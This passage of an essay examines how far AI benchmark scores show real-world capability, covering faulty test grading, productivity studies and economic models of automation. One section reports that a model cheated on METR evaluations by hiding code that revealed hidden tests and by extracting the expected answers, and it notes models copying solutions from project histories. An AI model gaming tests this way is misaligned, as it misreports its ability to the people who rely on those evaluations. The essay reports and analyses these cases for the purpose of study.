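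Evidence that a model remembers some answers doesn't show how much of its score comes from memory. One clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had one. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen over the preceding six months.

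### Faulty grading

OpenAI also had engineers audit 138 of the 500 problems, choosing those that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't ask for. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

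The engineers looked only at problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. They found 82 faulty problems, which means at least 16.4% of the 500 are faulty. Tests that are too strict lower the score of a model that works out its own fix. They favor a model that has memorized the original fix, because it can supply the arbitrary name the test expects.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had presented as harder, more realistic and resistant to contamination. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, with five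 reviewing each task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. A separate audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two estimates measure different things because OpenAI's also includes tasks whose tests are too lenient, which doesn't make them unsolvable.

Lenient tests are the fault that directly raises scores, because they let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents in 4.1%. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so at least ten points of the final score must have come from broken tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI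 coding test is broken*, some models also copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories, and the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings for that reason.

Even so, broken tasks could have added at most 30 points to the 57-point rise, so at least 27 came from sound tasks. Copying could explain some of those 27, but models very probably did get much better at this kind of problem.

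### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's time horizons depend on grading too. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

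The estimate changes greatly with the treatment of these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure can underrate a model that might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it hasn't done. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks, of which METR had few. Only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

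The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

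The strict rule has some merit for P2, because an employer wants a working program rather than a way past the tests. But a workplace may have fewer or different loopholes than a test environment, and METR thinks the wording of its instructions may also affect how often models cheat.

### Training for the test

Developers can also raise a score without leaked answers by training a model on many similar problems. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, says this happened to some extent with ARC-AGI, Chollet's series of puzzles. After such training, a good score is weaker evidence of the general ability the puzzles are meant to test.

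One way to check is to use a related test that nobody has a reason to train for. Burnham's example is Epoch AI's chess puzzles. A system that can reason through very hard mathematics should also be able to reason through chess puzzles, yet models made only halting progress on them, presumably because AI companies care less about chess. Keeping a test secret helps, but a company may still buy training exercises that happen to resemble it.

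If a developer trains a model on thousands of bookkeeping tasks and its bookkeeping score goes up, the model has probably become better at bookkeeping. The score is misleading only as evidence that the model can learn unfamiliar work. The task-by-task argument can therefore hold even with a good deal of targeted training, as long as developers can provide such training for one kind of work after another.

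The human scores published beside a benchmark can make models look weaker than they are compared with people. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault, in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, object to the claim that a human panel scored 100% on ARC-AGI-2. The figure means that at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. The average participant solved 66% of the puzzles they attempted, and could skip those that looked hard. A model that scored 70% could therefore be better than the average person on the panel while seeming far below "human level".

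### Tasks chosen because they fit in a test

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, covers a wide range of office work. Each task comes with the documents needed to do it and usually results in a single written document, which people grade. OpenAI hoped it would give early warning of automation. By early 2026 the best models were close to saturating it, but Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, didn't see a matching change in productivity statistics.

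The scores may be accurate even if they don't predict automation. Burnham thinks it would have been foolish to expect GDPval to predict it, because the tasks are so much more self-contained than a job. He cites his co-author Florian Brand, who likens a GDPval task to fixing a bug or adding a small feature in software. AI agents became good at both, and programmers now spend much of their time delegating and checking, but they still have jobs. The survey by Mertens and colleagues has the same limit, since every example contained all the information the model needed.

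A real assignment often starts with working out what the client wants and who has the figures. It's hard to test this part, because a test would need a simulated client and office, and graders would have to agree on what counts as a good outcome.

### One company's attempt to double its output

Better evidence on P2 comes from the use of AI at work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's head of technology set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for checking before it becomes part of the product. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

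Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Not all of the increase is due to AI, since other things at the company changed too. Developers started using AI at different times, so to isolate its effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with further use.

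The size of the effect is uncertain. Two methods compared developers who had started using AI only with those who hadn't yet, and gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The pull-request count was also a target, which developers could have met by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

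Human review did not keep up with the extra code. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes than before, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But this measure would miss defects that nobody had noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

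Human review was therefore the main limit once AI had made writing code fast. Slow adoption explains part of the delay, because the company took ten months to approach its target despite putting no cap on spending for AI tools. AI's weak ability with older code may also have contributed. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in earlier ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age alone may not explain the difference. He and his colleagues regard their results as an upper limit for the industry because the conditions were so favourable.

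### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked later stages of the work, closer to the user. They combined public data on more than 100,000 developers from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with records of their use of AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year may have been using it privately.

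The researchers estimated the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone. Lines of code rose about 17-fold. Commits, the sets of related changes that developers save, rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four.

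Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still have to do, reviewing the code and managing the releases. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both had equal weight in a single stage of production, even unlimited AI output would raise that stage's production by only about 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)).

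That explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from weak AI ability. If much AI-written code weren't worth releasing, lines of code would also rise sharply while releases hardly moved. The elasticity doesn't show which explanation is right, because the researchers inferred it from the same shrinking gains. They acknowledge a similar ambiguity in the app marketplaces, where the new apps may be poor or users may not have found them yet. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

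The need for human review depends partly on AI's ability. People check AI's code because they can't rely on it, and Demirer and colleagues expect review to become less of a constraint if AI produces code that needs less checking. A shortage of reviewers may therefore be evidence that AI isn't reliable enough, and a typical benchmark doesn't measure reliability separately from average success.

### Agents and profits

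*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. At organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same share as the year before.

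The survey points mainly to slow adoption. The organisations with large gains, about 6%, had redesigned how they work instead of adding AI to existing routines. About a fifth of respondents said that the running costs of AI had limited their use of it. The survey didn't measure whether AI could have done the work, so it can't rule out weak AI ability.

Survey answers are also imprecise, because people often misjudge their own productivity. The question about earnings recorded only whether AI had any effect, so a company whose gain from AI grew from 1% of earnings to 4% would appear unchanged. But the share reporting large gains was also flat, so the results give no sign of a hidden, broad surge in profits.

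### The case for benchmarks

Burnham, in the discussion at Epoch AI, argues that people expect too much of benchmarks. Unless someone cheats, he says, a high score shows that a system can do tasks like those in the test. His example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written so that a web search alone won't find the answers. A model that does well on it can answer other self-contained expert questions, but GPQA wasn't designed to test whether a model can do a scientist's job.

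Adamczewski agrees that benchmarks are useful but is less comfortable with this defence. In 2020, he would have expected AI that could answer such questions to affect the economy much more than it did when models got about half of them right. He suspects that test makers will keep having this problem, because long, messy work is hard to turn into a test. His view fits the GDPval case better. If high scores repeatedly lead well-informed people to expect too much, the tests probably leave out something that matters, and careless reading doesn't fully explain the mistake. Burnham replies that large investments and growing revenue from AI are real effects too, and that benchmark scores had correctly indicated something important.

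Neither Burnham nor Adamczewski is very worried about saturation. A saturated test still shows that the best models can do the tasks in it. Burnham thinks even a benchmark that models solve on the day of its release is informative, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result. Good tests can also stay useful when methods change. GPQA came out in late 2023, before today's reasoning models, and Burnham estimates that it wasn't saturated until two years later. Harder tests cost more to build, but Adamczewski expects the value of knowing what AI can do to rise as well.

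Several newer tests try to come closer to real work or real research:

- MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, gives a model a program's documentation and a copy that it can run but whose code it can't read. The model has to write a new program that behaves in exactly the same way.
- FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of unsolved mathematical problems that mathematicians would like to see solved, each with a computer program that can check a proposed solution.
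- The Remote Labor Index uses real commissions from the freelance website Upwork. Human graders judge whether a client who had accepted the original work would also have accepted the AI's.

MirrorCode shows how quickly models can become capable of even long projects. By early 2026, the best models could recreate a document converter originally written in about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guesses that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI, though nobody has timed it. Before the benchmark came out, models had already saturated many of the tasks he had designed to be hard. But MirrorCode specifies the desired result exactly and lets the model test its work against a perfect example, which few employers can do.

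The Remote Labor Index produced very different results at about the same time. One model, asked to draw the Superman logo, submitted an unrecognisable blob. Many of the commissions involve pictures or other media, so the contrast reflects the kind of output as well as how precisely the task is specified. FrontierMath: Open Problems largely avoids the question of whether test tasks stand for real work, because a solution would be valuable in itself, but it covers only problems whose solutions a computer can check.

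### What a higher score means for a job

Suppose the best score on a well-made test of bug-fixing rises from 40% to 80%. It's reasonable to infer that AI can now fix many more bugs like those in the test when it's given a clear description and the relevant code. A manager could sensibly try it on the next batch of bug reports before asking a developer.

Out of 100 attempted fixes, the number of failures has dropped from 60 to 20, but if nobody knows which 20 are wrong, someone still has to check all 100. The company can skip some checks only when failures are rare or minor enough to let some through. Developers also decide which bugs matter and deal with users who can't describe what went wrong, and the test covers neither. So the higher score doesn't mean that the company needs only a fifth of its developers, or that they will fix twice as many bugs.

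A low score doesn't guarantee that a job is safe, either. The test may reject good work, as SWE-bench Verified did, or the score may soon rise quickly. Employers can also change the job to suit AI by writing clearer specifications, dividing work into self-contained pieces and automating the checks. The company that He and colleagues studied had begun to do this when it let AI review and approve some of its code. P2 may therefore be false of a job today and become true later because the employer has made the work more like a test.

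## Whether the list of tasks can be finished, and what finishing it would mean

P3 requires the list of tasks to have an end, so it would fail if machines could never do some kinds of work. In 2003 the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane argued that machines could take over "routine" tasks, which people can describe in explicit rules. Machines have since learned to diagnose some medical conditions as accurately as doctors, even though diagnosis had seemed out of reach because doctors rely on judgement that they can't fully explain. The machines didn't need to copy that judgement, and often worked by comparing an image of the complaint with many thousands of earlier ones.

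Many economists have since given up fixed boundaries between human and machine tasks. They expect machines to take over tasks gradually and in an unpredictable order, a process sometimes called task encroachment. In their models, tasks lie along a line, and a movable cut-off separates those that machines do from those that people do. The position of the cut-off depends on cost as well as ability. For example, some robots fold laundry better than a cleaner does but cost more.

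People might still have some work even if machines did everything better. Suppose an AI system is a thousand times as productive as a person at designing drugs and twice as productive at gardening. As long as such systems are scarce, its owner gains more by using it to design drugs and paying a person to garden. This is comparative advantage, and it doesn't guarantee the person a living wage. People may also prefer that humans do some tasks. The world chess champion lost to a computer in 1997, yet chess between humans is as popular as ever. And people may think it wrong to leave some decisions, such as a criminal sentence, to a machine. These preferences and moral objections can change, though, if the machine's results become good enough.

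### New tasks

Automation can finish the list of tasks only if people stop adding to it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who argue that automation takes old tasks away from workers, but people also create new tasks in which workers have the advantage. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones mention this as a possible reason why growth rates, and the division of income between workers and owners of capital, stayed fairly stable through most of the twentieth century. People may have invented new tasks about as fast as machines took over old ones.

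AI is already creating some tasks, such as directing AI systems and checking what they produce (*The Novelty Bottleneck*, 2026). *What will be left for us to work on?* cites two other popular examples. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to open, so the number of human tellers grew, and the number of radiologists has grown since a famous prediction that AI would nearly eliminate them. These cases are evidence against rapid job losses, but they are less relevant here because they mostly show people doing more of an old task, which doesn't add to the list.

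New tasks delay the end of the list, just as new sheep delay the end of the count. If the list starts with 1,000 tasks and AI automates 100 a year, AI will finish it in 10 years if no tasks are added, in about 17 if 40 are added each year, and never if 100 are added each year.

This calculation assumes that every new task starts out as human work. A power loom could only weave, so any new kind of work in the textile industry went to people. A language model can attempt a new task as soon as someone describes it. If AI could do half of each year's 100 new tasks from the start, only 50 a year would join the human list, and the list would be finished in 20 years. The software company that He and colleagues studied had already handed AI part of the job of checking AI's work, even though this looks like the new task safest from automation, since it exists because people don't trust AI.

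It's also debatable how many tasks are really new. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat the list as fixed and describe inventions as new procedures for old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. The list may hardly grow if it contains only broad tasks like tilling, but it may grow every year if each procedure counts as a separate task. So whether P3 is true depends partly on how finely we divide work into tasks.

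### When the finish line moves

People can also discover that a task is much larger than they thought. *The AI Progress Paradox* makes this argument about cancer as well as self-driving cars. Researchers first needed drugs that would attack cancer cells. They then found that a drug that worked for one patient failed for another, and realised that cancer was many diseases. After that they had to spare healthy cells, reach the inside of solid tumours and stop tumours from evolving resistance. A researcher from the 1970s would find today's treatments miraculous, but cancer is still the second most common cause of death in the United States.

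The essay explains the shifting standards for AI in the same way. People once assumed that a computer would have to think to play chess, since the only known chess players were people. Then programs played well by searching through possible moves, which showed that chess didn't require general intelligence. Critics call this change of standards moving the goalposts. According to the essay, people learn what the standard should be by building machines that meet the old one.

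That is a reasonable defence of changing the definition of AGI, but a new definition doesn't undo the gains. The chess program still wins, and the cancer drugs still lengthen lives. A long series of partial successes could meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI even if each one revealed more work to do. The argument is stronger as a warning about dates, because people who estimate the remaining work from the part they can already see will tend to predict too early a date.

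### Why the last tasks matter most

A bottleneck task is one that AI can't yet do and that limits the output of the whole process. A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, shows how strong the limit is. If AI automates a share *f* of the working time on a job and does that part *s* times as fast, the job takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of its former time. The overall speed-up is therefore

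1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

| Share of working time automated | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | Unlimited |

When people still do half the work, making AI faster raises output very little. Automating the remaining work raises it far more, especially near the end. If AI working at 100 times human speed took over one more percentage point of the work each year, the step from 50% to 51% would raise output by 2%. The step from 98% to 99% would raise it by half, and the last step would double it. Steady progress through the list of tasks can therefore have modest effects for decades and then very large ones within a few years.

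This helps explain why steadily rising test scores have not yet led to a surge in output. But it is weak evidence that the surge will come, because the effects would also be modest if AI never learned to do the last tasks.

The formula assumes that the remaining work stays the same size. *What will be left for us to work on?* estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineers' work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance, and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. If AI wrote code instantly, the formula would give a 1.5-fold speed-up. But if the other two-thirds grew by half, because there was more code to understand and test, there would be no speed-up. According to the talk, this part of the work appears to be growing. However, a company can sometimes drop a human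 step once it trusts the AI.

### Twenty steps in a row

AI can do every step of a job well and still fail at the job. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the job 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 90% per step, it completes the job 12% of the time, at 99%, 82%, and at 99.9%, 98%. Slow, steady gains in reliability at each step can therefore take success at the whole job from rare to normal.

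The calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. An agent that catches and fixes four out of five mistakes cuts its error rate per step from 5% to 1%, which raises its success rate over 20 steps from 36% to 82%. Checking its work can therefore help a system as much as making far fewer mistakes in the first place.

AI agents' reliability seems to have improved slowly. *What will be left for us to work on?* reports a comparison of models that three leading companies released over about 24 months. The researchers judged reliability by whether an agent gave consistent results, coped with small changes in its surroundings, could tell afterwards whether it had succeeded, and avoided irreparable damage when it failed. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. The comparison used two benchmarks, so the size of the gap may differ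 in other kinds of work.

### Weak links in the economy

Aghion and colleagues apply the logic of bottlenecks to a whole economy. In simplified form, total output in their model is

*Y* = [*f* *a*^ρ + (1 − *f*) *h*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *f* is the share of tasks that machines do, *a* is the amount of each automated task, and *h* is the amount of each human task. ρ is negative, so more of one task is a poor replacement for too little of another. With ρ = −1, *h* = 1 and *a* = *s*, this becomes the speed-up formula.

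The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967. When farming becomes more productive, food gets cheaper and farming's share of the economy shrinks. Spending shifts to services whose productivity has barely risen, which holds back overall growth. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If that fraction is 10%, a list of 1,000 tasks still has about 349 after ten years and about ten after 44, and the number never reaches zero. In their simulation, growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

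Explosive growth is possible in the same framework. If machines do every task in the production of goods, the growth rate keeps rising. If they do every task in research, output becomes infinite in a finite time, which is best read as a sign that the model no longer applies. When ρ is negative, both results require machines to do all the tasks. When ρ is zero, tasks replace one another more easily, and automating half of them can be enough if new ideas raise output strongly. Aghion and colleagues consider negative values more natural. If ρ were positive, new ideas wouldn't require researchers, and accumulating machines would be enough for explosive growth even without further automation.

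### How much the weak links hold back

Jones and Tonetti estimate the size of these effects. If AI did everything software now does, but with unlimited productivity, GDP would rise by about 2%, because software makes up about 2% of the economy. If AI did half of all human work this way, which is about a third of GDP, output would rise by 18%. The 18% figure depends heavily on how easily tasks can replace one another. If they can do so somewhat more easily, the gain is 50%, and if more easily still, output more than triples. The calculation holds the output of all other tasks constant, so it leaves out whatever displaced workers could add there.

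Jones and Tonetti also simulate two futures. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. They expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

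In the slower simulation, an economy that will finish the list and one that never will are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Near-term growth statistics may therefore provide very little evidence about whether P3 is true.

The simulations depend on a rough measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks American industries had automated in each period, a step they themselves call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performs. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points. The historical result most relevant to the sheep analogy is that the United States would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since 1950 if businesses had automated no further tasks after that year, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they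 already performed.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the dispute about AI and growth to these weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the analysis but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because AI would automate tasks earlier. The essay cites a figure of 13% for Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, presumably from another version of their paper. Both sides agree that the last tasks are decisive but disagree about how soon AI will do them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* mentions a 2026 model in which bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough.

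Some tasks could stay human without limiting growth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives Restrepo's formal definition, in which a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of the task, or the value of a little more of it, also grows without limit. Electrical wiring is probably a bottleneck, because a growing economy needs more buildings, but professional football probably isn't, because an economy can grow a thousandfold without more matches. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises Restrepo's account of an economy with AGI, in which AI eventually does all the bottleneck tasks and growth then depends on computing power. P3 therefore requires only the bottleneck tasks to be automated, and people could still play chess and make furniture by hand.

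AI may cause serious harm before it brings large economic gains. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only when AI has eliminated the vast majority of weak links, whereas damage to a single link can do great harm. His example is a criminal who uses AI with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system. Karnofsky's definition also counts AI as transformative if surveillance or autonomous weapons drive the transition, so AI could be transformative even if it can't yet do most of the tasks on the list.

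### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

Aghion and colleagues take the pace of automation as given. Davidson (2023) tried to estimate it for Open Philanthropy in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020, so work that people invented later couldn't lengthen the list.

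The model starts from the amount of computation that would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods. Companies get closer to this amount as their effective compute grows. Once AI can do part of the research, it speeds up progress toward the next AI. The time between AI doing 20% of the tasks and doing all of them depends largely on how much more effective compute the full set requires.

Suppose, for illustration, that it needs 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the passage takes four years. If AI's help raises that growth to a hundredfold a year at the halfway point, the second half takes one year instead of two, for a total of three years.

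Progress in Davidson's model has no sudden jumps. Astral Codex Ten compares its path to a face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the next, but which nobody would want to ski down. The model thus accepts the sheep-counter's premise that progress is continuous but rejects the conclusion that people would have plenty of time to adjust.

The forecast is hard to test after three years because it is unclear when AI passes the 20% mark, which is when the three years start. The 60% acceptance rate in the survey by Mertens and colleagues suggests that AI passed the mark some time ago. But if a task counts only once AI reaches 80% success on it, the three years had hardly begun in August 2025.

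Later work points in both directions. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still need humans to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. Scarcity makes a task expensive and so rewards whoever automates it, which means the last tasks could be automated sooner than their difficulty suggests. *What will be left for us to work on?* cites the history of electricity, in which factory owners gained little by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor and took about 40 years to reorganise their factories around the new source of power. Davidson's three-year figure covers only what AI could readily do, so even if he is right, the economic effects could take much longer.

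His list also leaves out physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* describes a case in which a single essential physical task that machines can't do keeps human labour necessary, even with unlimited computing power. Whether any such task exists depends on what robots can do, so we can't find out by counting cognitive tasks.

### From human tasks to superintelligence

Another claim in P4 is that finishing the list would lead to superintelligence. AI that could do everything on the list would already exceed AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it, because the list includes the work of the best surgeons and mathematicians, not only that of the median person.

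The further step to superintelligence relies mainly on copying AI systems and speeding them up. Genewein and colleagues add that a trained system can already take in several books within seconds, and that its working memory could become far larger than a person's. Identical copies can also pool their experience by averaging the changes that training makes to each copy's parameters.

With these advantages, AI could in principle meet even Genewein and colleagues' strict standard for superintelligence. Ten thousand experts working for ten years do 100,000 years of work. A hundred thousand AI copies at human speed, or a thousand at a hundred times human speed, could do as much in one year. That would also meet their further condition that superintelligence take perhaps a tenth of the time.

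The sum works only if the project can be split among copies. Some steps have to follow others, and extra copies can't speed those up, though faster thinking can. Neither helps with real-world processes that take a fixed time. According to *What will be left for us to work on?*, clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. An AI system might design a cancer drug in an afternoon, but finding out whether it works could still take a decade. Copies also share blind spots, so a thousand of them may misunderstand a problem in the same way.

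So it is fairly safe to conclude that an AI able to do every task on the list would work at superhuman speed and volume, at least on tasks that can be done on a computer. Whether speed and volume would produce kinds of insight that no person could reach is less certain. A list of human tasks can't test for such insights, because no person has ever had them.

### Disputes over general intelligence

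Two papers from 2026 question the idea behind P4 that AI climbs a scale past the human level to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that there is a single scale. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To turn that into one number, someone has to divide up the possible tasks and decide how much each counts. One reasonable set of weights might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally reasonable set might give it a very different one.

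They expect AI to have what they call strange intelligence, a mixture of superhuman abilities and mistakes that few people would make. We therefore can't conclude from a silly error that a system lacks intelligence, or from a brilliant test result that it is good at anything else. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which gives each system a single score, is compatible with their view. It covers systems that companies have built in similar ways and tested on tasks that people care about, so it can be useful for comparing those systems without measuring a single underlying quality that AI and people share.

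If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, there may be no particular day when AI reaches human level. It could be far better than people at most tasks and still fail at a few. Whether such an AI would be transformative depends on which tasks it fails at. Being bad at telling jokes would hardly matter, but if it often missed its own mistakes, that could be the bottleneck in almost every job.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and deny that people have general intelligence. People evolved to be good at what they needed to survive, and they notice few of the things they can't do. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the greatest chess player in history, but he plays badly compared with a program that isn't especially hard to write. People can't navigate by echo as bats do. A list of human tasks therefore leaves out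 abilities that might be valuable, and AI could acquire some of them long before it finished the list.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would cover every possible environment. They say a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt even that, and add that real brains have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Only their reply helps to decide what AI could do that people can't, because it concerns what a brain can do in practice rather than in principle.

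Goldfeder and colleagues would rather judge AI by how quickly it learns new tasks. They reject OpenAI's definition of AGI, a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, because an evaluator would have to test the system on an ever-growing set of tasks. Their measure suggests another way to look at P3. If people invent 100 tasks a year and AI takes three years to learn each one, there are always about 300 tasks that only people can do. If AI takes a month to learn each one, there are about eight. The list never ends in either case, but in the second it is so short, and tasks leave it so quickly, that it would hardly matter.

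## What current methods are said to lack

B1 is the premise that current methods lack a necessary ability and that more of the same will not supply it. People who accept B1 disagree about which ability is missing. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, points to learning on the job, and Chollet to learning from very few examples. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks AI needs a better model of the physical world, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks it needs reliable reasoning with symbols. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Thane Ruthenis, who both write about the prospects for AGI, doubt that language models can form new ideas. A weakness in one of these areas makes B1 true only if ordinary improvement can't fix it and transformative AI can't be reached without fixing it.

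### Learning on the job

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after training. An accountant who learns in March how a client wants her invoices still knows it in April, but a language model usually wouldn't, because its developers have frozen its parameters. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a user writing a paper with a model. When they start a second paper, the model has no memory of the first unless it kept notes or the user supplies the text again. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person can't form new lasting memories. The model has vast knowledge in its parameters, and its context window (the text it can take into account at once) holds hundreds of pages, but nothing passes from the window to the parameters.

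Developers can't solve this by continuing to train the model. A neural network uses the same parameters for many skills, so changing them to fit new examples can damage old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model trained for weeks on one firm's contracts might get worse at chemistry.

Patel set out the case in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools from language models to help produce his show, and had found it hard to get humanlike work out of them. He concluded that large companies had not rebuilt their work around AI because the models lacked basic abilities, not because their management was stodgy. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed with him about continual learning, while Anthropic head Dario Amodei was more optimistic.

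Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects future AI to resemble the brain, argues that predicting text can't produce the ability to keep learning. Suppose a model had to imitate a beginner who studies chess for a year. To keep predicting her moves, it would have to improve at chess as she did, so it would need a learning process of its own. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he allows that developers might write code that keeps collecting data and retraining the model, but the learning would then come from that loop, not from imitation.

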